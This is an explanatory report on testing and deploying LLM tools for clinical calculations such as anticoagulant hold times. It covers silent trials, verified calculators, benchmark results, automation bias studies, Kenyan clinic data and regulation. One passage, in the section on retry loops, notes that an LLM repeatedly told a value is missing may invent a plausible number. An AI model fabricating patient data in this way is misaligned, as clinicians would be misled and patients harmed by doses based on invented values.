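*STEP* (2026) defines a silent trial as one in which a frozen version of the system runs on live hospital data while clinicians can't see its output. Such a trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as a creatinine result that arrives only after the system has given its advice. A silent trial of hold times would store the system's answer for each patient and later compare it with a pharmacist's.

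Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a model this way from January to June 2024. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model predicted the length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services. The hospital hid the predictions and later compared them with the actual stays. Besides being safer, hiding them makes the measurement more accurate, because a doctor who sees a forecast of three days may plan the discharge around it and make it come true.

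*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical truth on site. No formal guideline for silent trials existed at the time of the review. The international CANAIRI project is working on one, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

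A silent trial can't show what clinicians would do with the advice. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that success in a silent trial doesn't by itself justify putting a system into clinical use. It also argues that each move to the next stage needs acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge and a way to reverse the move.

### A trial with patients

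Once clinicians can see the output, other reporting guidelines apply. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* lists DECIDE-AI for small early studies in live use, SPIRIT-AI for the protocols of comparative trials and CONSORT-AI for their results. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical LLMs that found only 19 prospective randomised trials using real-world data.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested dosing software that used a purpose-built algorithm, not an LLM. They randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes at three centres in China to insulin doses recommended by the software or chosen by senior physicians. Over five days, patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target blood sugar range, against 73.6% in the physician group. The confidence interval for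 the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better with the software. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything no more than 6 points worse, so the software passed. They reported the trial under CONSORT, the general guideline that CONSORT-AI extends.

The trial tested the system under supervision. Physicians reviewed all 760 recommendations and adopted 752. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar, but with 75 patients in the system's group, the true rate could still be as high as 4% by the 3/n rule. The trial also excluded people with severe kidney disease and those who had surgery during their stay, so it provides little evidence about doses around an operation.

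The last patients enrolled in September 2022 and the results appeared in May 2025. A consumer chatbot tested on that timetable would probably have been replaced several times before its results were published. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* recommends a new evaluation whenever the model, its thresholds or its inputs change.

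## Using verified software for the calculation

Testing shows how often a system is wrong, but it doesn't correct the errors. Many of them can be avoided by having a program that people have already tested apply the rule and do the arithmetic, while the LLM still interprets the request and the patient's notes.

### One hold time, step by step

Suppose a hospital builds such a system for hold times, and an anaesthetist asks when the 80-year-old woman on dabigatran can have her epidural. The LLM picks the right calculator from a list. It then extracts from her record the values the calculator needs, along with the words each value came from. Ordinary software checks these values before the calculation starts.

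| Input | Value | Source text (invented) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | Dabigatran, 150 mg twice daily | "dabigatran 150 mg BD" | The guideline covers this drug |
| Age and sex | 80, female | "80F" | Both present, adult age |
| Weight | 60 kg | "Wt 60 kg" | Unit present, plausible for her height |
| Creatinine | 1.4 mg/dL | "Cr 1.4 mg/dL, Sunday" | Unit present, plausible, recent |
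| Last dose | Monday, 8 a.m. | "last capsule 0800 Mon" | Date and time present, not in the future |

If every value passes, the tested code calculates her creatinine clearance as 30.4 mL/min, looks up the hold time of 120 hours and returns 8 a.m. on Saturday. The anaesthetist sees this result next to the inputs, their source text, the equation and the guideline edition. The code can also display a warning when the clearance is close to a threshold, as it is here.

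*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with similar checks. Before a calculator runs, the software confirms that every required value is present and of the right type, that any category is a permitted option, and that the units match. A further review compares the values with the patient's notes. If a check fails, the system returns the error to the LLM, which extracts the values again.

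This loop works for a misread value but is risky for one missing from the record, because LLMs often answer even when they lack information. A model that keeps receiving the message "creatinine missing" may eventually make up a plausible number. Asking the clinician would be safer.

Range checks also catch only some errors. If the laboratory reports creatinine as 124 micromoles per litre and the model labels it 124 mg/dL, any sensible range check will reject it. But a weight of 132 lb recorded as 132 kg would pass, because 132 kg is a possible adult weight, and the error would make her hold time two days too short. Comparing the weight with her height of 152 cm would expose the mistake, since 132 kg would give her a body mass index of 57. Showing the anaesthetist "132 lb" beside "132 kg" would also expose it.

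### LLMs with ready-made calculators

Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), a team from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, tested LLMs on 48 clinical calculations, ranging from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Websites such as MDCalc are designed for people, so the team built OpenMedCalc, a set of calculators that an LLM can use through tool calls. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* gives the results:

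| Models | Wrong answers without calculators | Wrong answers with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Meta's LLaMA | 88% | 16% |
| Based on OpenAI's GPT | 64% | 4.8% |

The calculators also worked better than letting the models look up information or run their own code. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, the team's account for a general audience, reports that accuracy rose "from 33% to over 95%". The 95% figure fits only the GPT-based models, since the LLaMA-based ones were still wrong about one time in six. If the calculators were correct, those errors came from choosing the wrong calculator, entering the wrong values or misreporting the result.

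### Code written for each patient

An LLM can write a short program for each question and have a computer run it, instead of using a ready-made calculator. This prevents arithmetic errors and works even if nobody has built a calculator for that question. But the clinician then relies on an untested program, and the LLM writes a different one for the next patient.

Running code is especially useful for questions about many patients at once, such as how many people on a list take a blood thinner and are not on dialysis. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested nine LLMs on tables of 5 to 25 emergency department visits from a New York hospital group. One task was to count the visits that met several conditions. GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time when it answered directly and 77.4% when it reasoned step by step. Even with reasoning,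 its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest.

GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models were almost always right when they wrote code for the same task. But Klang and colleagues tested each model on only 50 questions with code, compared with 1,250 for each of the other methods. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 50 questions would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. Other models couldn't use the method reliably. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the models with step-by-step reasoning, at 85.8%, but the researchers' software couldn't read the format of 98% of its replies in the code test. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the formatting failures may be less common today.

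Code for a clinical calculation is reliable only if it uses the correct formula. Wang and colleagues, whose step-by-step marking found faulty working behind correct totals, also designed a remedy called MedRaC. It searches a library for the formula, adds it to the prompt and has the LLM write a program to apply it. They compared MedRaC with step-by-step reasoning alone and with giving the model one worked example from the same calculator.

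| Model and type of question | Reasoning only | Worked example | MedRaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, equations | 8.3% | 21.0% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring rules | 6.8% | 25.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, equations | 43.4% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, scoring rules | 26.6% | 60.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o, equations | 43.9% | 54.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, scoring rules | 43.1% | 62.2% | 51.0% |

MedRaC did best on equations with all three models. On scoring rules, the two stronger models did about ten points better with a worked example than with MedRaC. Running code helps little with scoring rules, because the hard part is deciding which points the patient's notes justify. A worked example shows the model how someone made those decisions for another patient.

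A developer can also train a model to write the code. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) did this with small models in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, using questions from *MedCalc-Bench*. LLaMA3-8B answered 27.1% correctly with a worked example and step-by-step reasoning, 33.4% after training to give answers directly, and 54.4% after training to write a program. The figures for Mistral-7B were 16.1%, 37.3% and 57.9%. Training the models to write a program rather than answer directly therefore added about 21 percentage points for both.

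Even so, both models got more than 40% of the questions wrong. According to Ming and colleagues, the trained models still extracted wrong values and wrote wrong coefficients or unit conversions. A second round of training, on about 1,500 pairs of correct and faulty programs, added less than two points.

### Write once, test, then reuse

The October 2026 study *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* combined machine-written code with fixed calculators. GPT-5.5 wrote 55 programs from rules retrieved from the web. The system ran each program on eight sample patients and sent any errors back for up to four rounds of repair. It then used the same program for every patient who needed that calculator. Qwen3-8B extracted the values using a list of required fields and three examples.

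| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone, with a worked example | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B alone, trained to answer directly | 69.5% |
| Complete system without the field list and examples | 79.2% |
| Complete system without training for extraction | 83.7% |
| Complete system | 86.7% |

Fixed programs are only part of the reason for the 17-point gain over the trained model. The complete system also had GPT-5.5's knowledge and the rules from the web, which Qwen3-8B lacked when it worked alone. The same paper cites a result of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B and could run new code for each question. The half-point difference between Claude's result and the complete system's is too small to show that either is better.

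Being able to check fixed programs in advance is therefore a stronger reason to use them than their accuracy. The complete system used 55 programs for 1,100 patients. A pharmacist and a programmer could review all 55 and test each one on unusual cases before the first patient arrived. If the code were written afresh for each patient, they would have to review 1,100 programs, each just before somebody needed the answer.

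Fresh code can cover more calculations than verified software. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the calculators on three popular medical websites for *MedMCP-Calc* and had 1,173 after removing duplicates. Few hospitals could test that many. But an anaesthetic department uses the same few rules every day, so it could reasonably start by testing those and have the system decline everything else.

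### When the request doesn't name the calculator

*MedCalc-Bench* names the calculator in its questions, but a doctor is more likely to ask, "Is she safe for an epidural this week?" To answer, the system has to recognise that it needs a hold time, find the woman's weight and creatinine in the hospital's records, calculate her clearance and apply the timing rule to the result. An error at any of these steps can make the answer wrong.

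Zhu and colleagues tested 23 LLMs on 118 tasks of this more realistic kind. The requests were vague, and most tasks involved several calculators. The patients' data were in a database of nine tables, which the models had to search by writing queries. They could also search the web and run Python code. GPT-5 drafted the requests, the sequences of calculators and the invented patients' data, and the researchers reviewed them.

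| Model | Required calculators chosen | Required patient data found | Results correct | Python runs per task | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.93 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 19.3% | 1.0% | 3.41 | 0.08 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 8.21 | 8.49 |

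Claude Opus 4.5 had the best results, getting the right value for an average of 33.9% of the calculators in each task. The share of tasks it completed without error may well have been lower. A calculator's result can count only if the model chose that calculator, so Claude Opus 4.5 could have scored no higher than the two-thirds it chose correctly. It got the right value for roughly half of those.

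Zhu and colleagues describe the models as reluctant to use tools for calculation. That is true of GPT-5, which ran Python about six times in 100 tasks, but not of Claude Opus 4.5. Running more code didn't guarantee better results. Llama 3.1 70B ran Python almost as often as Claude Opus 4.5 but got nearly everything wrong. The researchers also trained a small model, CalcMate-30B, to plan the task and use every tool. Its share of correct results was more than three times the original model's 6.0%, but still below GPT-5's.

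Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 0.08 web searches per task, or about one in every 12 tasks, so it must have written most of its code from remembered rules. Using Python prevented arithmetic slips but could not correct a misremembered threshold. Ready-made calculators would have supplied the correct rules, but the test didn't include any, so the low scores are not evidence against verified software. They do show that choosing the calculator and finding the data remain difficult, and correct formulas alone would not solve either problem.

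Some of the answers marked as errors may also be defensible, because two doctors given the same vague request could choose different calculators, and the answer key accepts only one list. The leading models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a system can depend on being given the calculator's name. Their test includes 62 cases in which one calculator requires the result of another, as a hold time for dabigatran requires the creatinine clearance, and the requests describe a clinical goal instead of naming a calculator. MedRaC, which had handled named calculators well, scored 0% on these cases because its search never found a valid formula. A score of exactly zero probably reflects MedRaC's search method more than the difficulty of the cases.

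Zhao and colleagues' own system first rewrites the request in terms of the clinical situation, the likely measurements and the purpose of the calculation, then searches for matching calculators. On cases that needed several calculators, its share of correct scores was 22 percentage points higher than the best rival's. On the 62 linked cases, its advantage was 32 points for the first calculators in the chain but only 15 for the final ones, partly because wrong intermediate results carried over.

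A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty with a single-purpose tool. If the anaesthetist opens a hold-time calculator directly, the LLM only has to find a short, fixed list of facts and doesn't have to infer what kind of answer she wants.

### How small reading errors add up

The remaining risk comes mostly from those facts. A hold time for dabigatran requires five: the drug, and the patient's age, sex, weight and creatinine. Suppose the LLM extracts each one correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all five are correct is

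$$0.98^{5} \approx 0.90$$

so about one patient in ten has at least one wrong value, even though the calculator works perfectly. For the longest scoring rule in *MedCalc-Bench*, which needs 31 facts, the chance falls to 0.98³¹, or about 53%. To get all five facts right for 99% of patients, the model would need to be right about 99.8% of the time on each.

In practice, errors aren't independent, and some don't affect the result. In the October 2026 study, Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of the required values correctly. The 55 calculators need about six values each on average, so at that accuracy the formula predicts at least one wrong value in about 14% of cases, or more than 150 of the 1,100. Only 80 of the wrong answers involved a misread value, probably because several errors occurred in the same note or a wrong value made no difference to the answer. For example, reading an age as 71 instead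 of 72 doesn't change a score that gives the same points to everyone over 65.

Assuming that checks miss errors independently can also be too optimistic. If the model opens the wrong patient's record, every value may be plausible and correctly labelled but belong to someone else. The checks on units and ranges would all pass, and the mistake might be visible only in the source text.

### Faults in fixed software

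Verified software can also contain errors, and because it runs the same calculation for every patient, one fault can affect many people. In May 2016 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, warned of a fault in the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a records system that many general practices in England use. QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and doctors use the result to decide whether to offer a cholesterol-lowering statin. The fault, which dated back to 2009, made some patients' risk look too high and others' too low, so practices had to identify the people affected and review their treatment. The equation was sound, but the software applied it incorrectly and still produced believable percentages.

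Machine-written calculators carry the same risk. GPT-5.5's steroid program, which mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone, came into use after the check on eight sample patients. The paper acknowledges that eight random patients may not cover every branch of a program. If a fault affects one patient in ten, the chance that none of the eight reveals it is

$$0.9^{8} \approx 0.43$$

and if it affects one in a hundred, the chance is 92%. Testers can do much better by choosing the cases deliberately. For dabigatran, they would include clearances just below, at and just above 30 and 50 mL/min, along with every drug whose name contains another drug's name.

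A large library makes thorough checking harder. *AgentMD* used an LLM to turn published medical papers into 2,164 calculators, of which more than 90% passed automated tests. According to the review that reported Goodell and colleagues' results, AgentMD's calculation logic is 87.6% accurate. If that rate holds across the library, nearly 270 calculators contain faulty logic, and a clinician cannot tell which ones.

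Developers also copy each other's code. Zhao and colleagues took the logic of 46 calculators from *MedCalc-Bench* and describe it as validated, but four months earlier Krohn-Grimberghe's audit had reported more than 20 faults in the benchmark's programs. Any faults that remained in the version they used would have passed into the new system. The same faults might also have affected the answer key, and testing the system against that key would then not reveal them.

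A fault in a fixed program is at least easier to correct. The hospital can repair the code for everyone at once and add a test for the case that exposed the fault. If the system has stored each patient's inputs and the program version, staff can rerun the old calculations and list the patients whose results change. If an LLM wrote code for each patient and then discarded it, staff would have to check every answer separately.

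## Checking by clinicians, hospitals and regulators

A verified calculator still returns a wrong hold time if an LLM gives it a wrong weight, so hospitals rely on clinicians to catch errors the software misses. How many they catch depends on how they check. In a nominal review, the clinician reads the AI's answer and approves it if it looks reasonable. In an independent check, the clinician works out the answer from the original data before seeing the AI's, then compares the two.

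Suppose a chatbot tells the team treating the 80-year-old woman on dabigatran to wait 72 hours. A pharmacist who only reviews the reply sees a fluent explanation and a familiar number, because 72 hours is the guideline's time for patients with better kidney function. To check independently, the pharmacist would instead use the laboratory result and weight chart to calculate a clearance of 30.4 mL/min, look up the corresponding wait of 120 hours, and write it down before opening the chatbot's reply. The two-day difference would then be hard to miss.

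Some invented figures show the difference. An AI system gets 100 of 1,000 hold times wrong, and reviewers who only read its answers approve half of the wrong ones, so 50 reach patients. If the reviewers calculate for themselves and make mistakes 7% of the time, about as often as the nurses in Levin and colleagues' dosing test, both answers are wrong in only

$$100 \times 0.07 = 7 \text{ cases}$$

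and a wrong time gets through unnoticed only if both arrive at the same one. The price is extra work. The reviewers will be right and the AI wrong in 93 cases, and the reverse will happen in another 63, so somebody has to settle at least 156 disagreements.

The calculation assumes that the pharmacist and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If a nurse has charted 132 lb as 132 kg, both will use the wrong weight and agree. The AI is also unlikely to flag the error. Sivanathan and colleagues cite tests in which models given a made-up laboratory value, sign or diagnosis reasoned from it in 50% to 82% of cases. An independent check therefore has to go back to the original measurement where possible.

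### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of it in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate LLM output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers.

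| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If these averages cover all six cases and the three sound recommendations did not lower accuracy, the whole fall comes from the three cases with planted errors, and the physicians would have named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

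The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everybody took it. The trial was small, and its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the results cover 44. The AI's advice contained errors in half the cases, a higher rate than most clinicians would meet. Clinicians might put more trust in a system that is nearly always right, which would make its rare errors harder to notice.

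A calculation is also easier to check than a diagnosis. An anaesthetist who doubts a hold time can look it up in a table within a minute, but no table exists for a puzzling set of symptoms. However, the physicians in Pakistan also had other resources available, and many still followed the wrong advice.

Earlier experiments had similar results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

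*Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study it cites, erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

One trial in ordinary care found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because a doctor who adopts one wrong suggestion in fifty still writes notes much like other doctors'.

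### Who should answer first

If seeing the AI's answer first biases clinicians, they should do better when they commit to their own answer before seeing it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order matters in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The trial involved 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both.

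Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient.

That result may not count against independent checking, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored higher than either group of physicians did with it. When the AI is usually right, a procedure that nudges people towards its answers will raise their scores. Even in this study, consulting the AI after answering lowered the score for those key decisions in 12 cases and raised it in 52. The trial in Pakistan covers the opposite situation.

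Who answered first also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the physician's first three in 58 cases. All three appeared on the AI's list in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it had already read the physician's answer. A chatbot, like a clinician, is therefore a less independent check once it has seen the other's figure. An anaesthetist who types "I make it 72 hours, is that right?" loses much of the value of a second opinion.

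A warning label might help people who do see the AI's answer first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

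The colour of the light came from the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. This will expose a mistake that only one model makes, but if all three have learned the 2018 hold times, they will give an outdated answer a green light. A pharmacist who checks the answer against the current guideline avoids this problem.

### Harmful advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of routine care, with no planted errors. It covers visits to 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians, run most consultations there. They could click a button to send the patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get suggestions about diagnosis, tests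 and treatment. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these visits.

| Finding | Visits |
|---|---|
| AI's advice judged potentially harmful | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful advice fully adopted | 25 |
| Harmful advice partly adopted | 42 |
| Risk in the clinician's first notes fully removed after the AI's advice | 67 |
| Risk in the clinician's first notes partly removed | 51 |

Clinicians followed harmful advice, at least in part, in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because by the 3/n rule, 67 cases without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 4.5%.

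Agweyu and colleagues contrast the 58% adoption rate for harmful advice with 22% for beneficial advice and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. Reviewers rated 37 of the 115 harmful responses as major concerns (one reviewer gave ten of these ratings), and a later audit of the major ones found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. This makes the comparison not quite fair, because a clinician "adopts" an endorsement by changing nothing, while good advice counts as adopted only if she edits her notes. Clinicians made no AI-related change in 62% of all visits, so inertia alone would produce much of the gap. The 58% is best read as the share of harmful advice that matched the final notes, and the AI caused only some of those errors.

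Most of the wrong or unsafe doses that the panel found were in the clinicians' own first notes, which had 61. Only six of the AI's harmful responses involved such a dose. These counts aren't comparable as error rates, because the AI was commenting on a plan and often had no dose to work out.

### Errors that the advice prevented

The first notes contained some safety concern in 547 of the 1,469 visits, or 37%, so there was much for decision support to prevent. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a later version of the same tool, which ran in the background of each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, which made the model, carried out the study.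 UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautions that a high starting error rate and how the researchers measured errors may have inflated the reductions.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether the AI improved patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, the researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at the same network to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

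The raw rates don't allow a reliable comparison because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the AI prevents treatment failure, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the AI.

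The odds that reviewers found a treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the AI. Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully and ignored 232, and the reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. So in these clinics, failing to act on sound advice was a bigger problem than trusting bad advice.

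Training people to be more sceptical of AI may prevent some automation bias, but it could also lead them to ignore more correct alerts, so the two problems need different remedies.

### Controls that don't rely on memory

A hospital can also set up its systems so that a mistake can't easily reach the patient, whoever made it. London Health Sciences Centre in Ontario, Canada, did this for a danger that anaesthetists know well, giving heparin too soon after placing an epidural catheter. According to ASRA Pain Medicine's *System Controls Can Prevent Dangerous Blood Thinner Errors After Epidural Procedures* (2026), staff now identify before surgery which patients will have an epidural, and confirm the catheter during surgery. Alerts appear in the electronic record, and a hard stop in the pharmacy system blocks the drug if the timing is wrong.

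The block works the same way whether a doctor or a chatbot chose the wrong time, so the project is relevant even though it didn't involve AI. If a surgeon orders heparin to be restarted too early because of a chatbot's answer, the pharmacy can't dispense it.

ASRA Pain Medicine, which gave the project a patient safety award, reports that early audits found no further inadvertent doses, but it doesn't say how many patients were audited. If the mistake had been happening once in 200 epidurals, an audit of 100 would find none about 60% of the time even if the new controls did nothing. The design is still convincing because nobody has to remember the rule when ordering. It does depend on staff recording the catheter, since the software can't block a drug for an epidural it has no record of.

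Other controls catch other errors.

| Control | An error it would stop | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit in the pump or ordering system | Meropenem for the 10 kg child at 13 mg/kg per hour instead of 1.3 | 25 mL of local anaesthetic for a woman whose own limit is 19 mL |
| Order block linked to the record | Heparin while an epidural catheter is in place and the wait isn't over | The same order when nobody has recorded the catheter |
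| Pharmacist's independent check | A 72-hour hold for a patient who needs 120 hours | A wrong weight in the chart that both answers rely on |

A general dose limit stops only doses that would be wrong for almost anyone. Detecting a dose that is wrong for one patient requires a calculation from that patient's data. If the hospital has a verified calculator, the ordering system can run it on every relevant order and compare the result with the clinician's entry. This frees the pharmacist to review borderline cases, such as a woman whose clearance is 0.4 above a threshold.

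Doctors need to be able to override a block. The doctors treating the man with the stent in his liver artery knowingly broke the guideline's waiting time, and he recovered. A block with no override would have stopped them. Requiring a second doctor's approval and a written reason would keep overrides possible but make them harder to use by habit.

### Logs, incident reports and updates

Staff can report the errors they notice, but that isn't enough to monitor a hold-time system. A bleed in the spinal canal follows roughly one epidural in 150,000. Suppose a wait that is too short multiplies the risk a hundredfold, to one in 1,500. A chatbot could then cause 500 such waits, and the chance that not one of those patients would bleed is

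$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}500}\right)^{500} \approx 0.72$$

The hospital would probably have no injury to investigate and might conclude that the chatbot was safe.

A log of the AI's answers would reveal the problem much sooner. *From model failure to system harm* uses the Kenyan results to argue that monitoring should separately record the AI's output, the clinician's use of it and the patient's outcome. An entry for the woman on dabigatran could look like this.

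| What the system stores | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Question and data | Hold time for dabigatran 150 mg twice daily, age 80, 60 kg, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL |
| Model, version and time | The exact version, Monday, 9:10 a.m. |
| Answer | 72 hours |
| What the clinician did | Ordered 120 hours after an independent check |
| Outcome | Epidural on Saturday, no bleed |

The third row shows a dangerous error that a pharmacist happened to catch. Staff who looked only at outcomes would count it as a success, but a pharmacist who reviewed 50 randomly chosen entries a month would find others like it. The fourth row shows whether clinicians correct such errors or pass them on. If clinicians start to approve nearly everything, either the system has improved or they have stopped checking, and the monthly review can help show which.

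The version matters because companies replace models without much notice. A hospital that keeps a fixed set of test cases from before the system went live can rerun them after each change. Suppose the old version made no dangerous errors on 100 different cases and the new one makes them 5% of the time. The chance that the retest shows no dangerous errors is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the new rate is 1%, the chance is 37%, so a small set will probably detect a large deterioration but can easily miss a slight one. A clinician who uses a public chatbot on her own phone lacks this protection, since the hospital has no log and may not know that the model has changed.

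### United States: can the clinician review the basis?

Device regulators look mainly at how a company intends its software to be used. An LLM sold for calculating doses can therefore be a medical device, while the same LLM offered as a general assistant can fall outside device law.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support for health professionals from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

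- it does not analyse a medical image or a signal, such as the pressure wave from an arterial line
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

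In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions. The last condition matters most for dosing tools. A calculator that displays the patient's values, the equation and the guideline edition meets it easily. An LLM's explanation is harder to assess because the number may not follow from it, as with Claude's dose of meropenem. A clinician can study the explanation and still not know why the model chose that number, but if the reply also reproduces the guideline's table, she can check the number against that instead.

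The law requires only that the clinician be able to review the basis for the software's recommendation, not that she actually review it. The physicians in Pakistan were also able to check ChatGPT's diagnoses. Software can meet the legal condition even if clinicians review its recommendations only nominally.

Under the FDA's interpretation, advice for time-critical decisions fails the condition because a clinician who must act at once has no time to examine the basis for the advice. This makes sense when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, since even a fast reply leaves only seconds to think. A hold time isn't time-critical when the operation is next week, but it can become so when a patient with a broken hip arrives at night.

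Under the 2026 revision, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change suits a hold-time tool, because a guideline usually sets one time for each patient. It also removes a reason to show alternatives, which might have prompted the clinician to think.

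### European Union: device classes and a later date for AI

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, which means an outside body has to assess the product before the company can sell it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A hold time that is too short can cause permanent paralysis, so on a literal reading a hold-time calculator belongs in class III with pacemakers, however simple its arithmetic. A hospital that builds a tool only for its own patients can avoid the outside assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs.

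The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. A calculator that follows only rules written by people isn't AI under the Act, so only device law applies to it.

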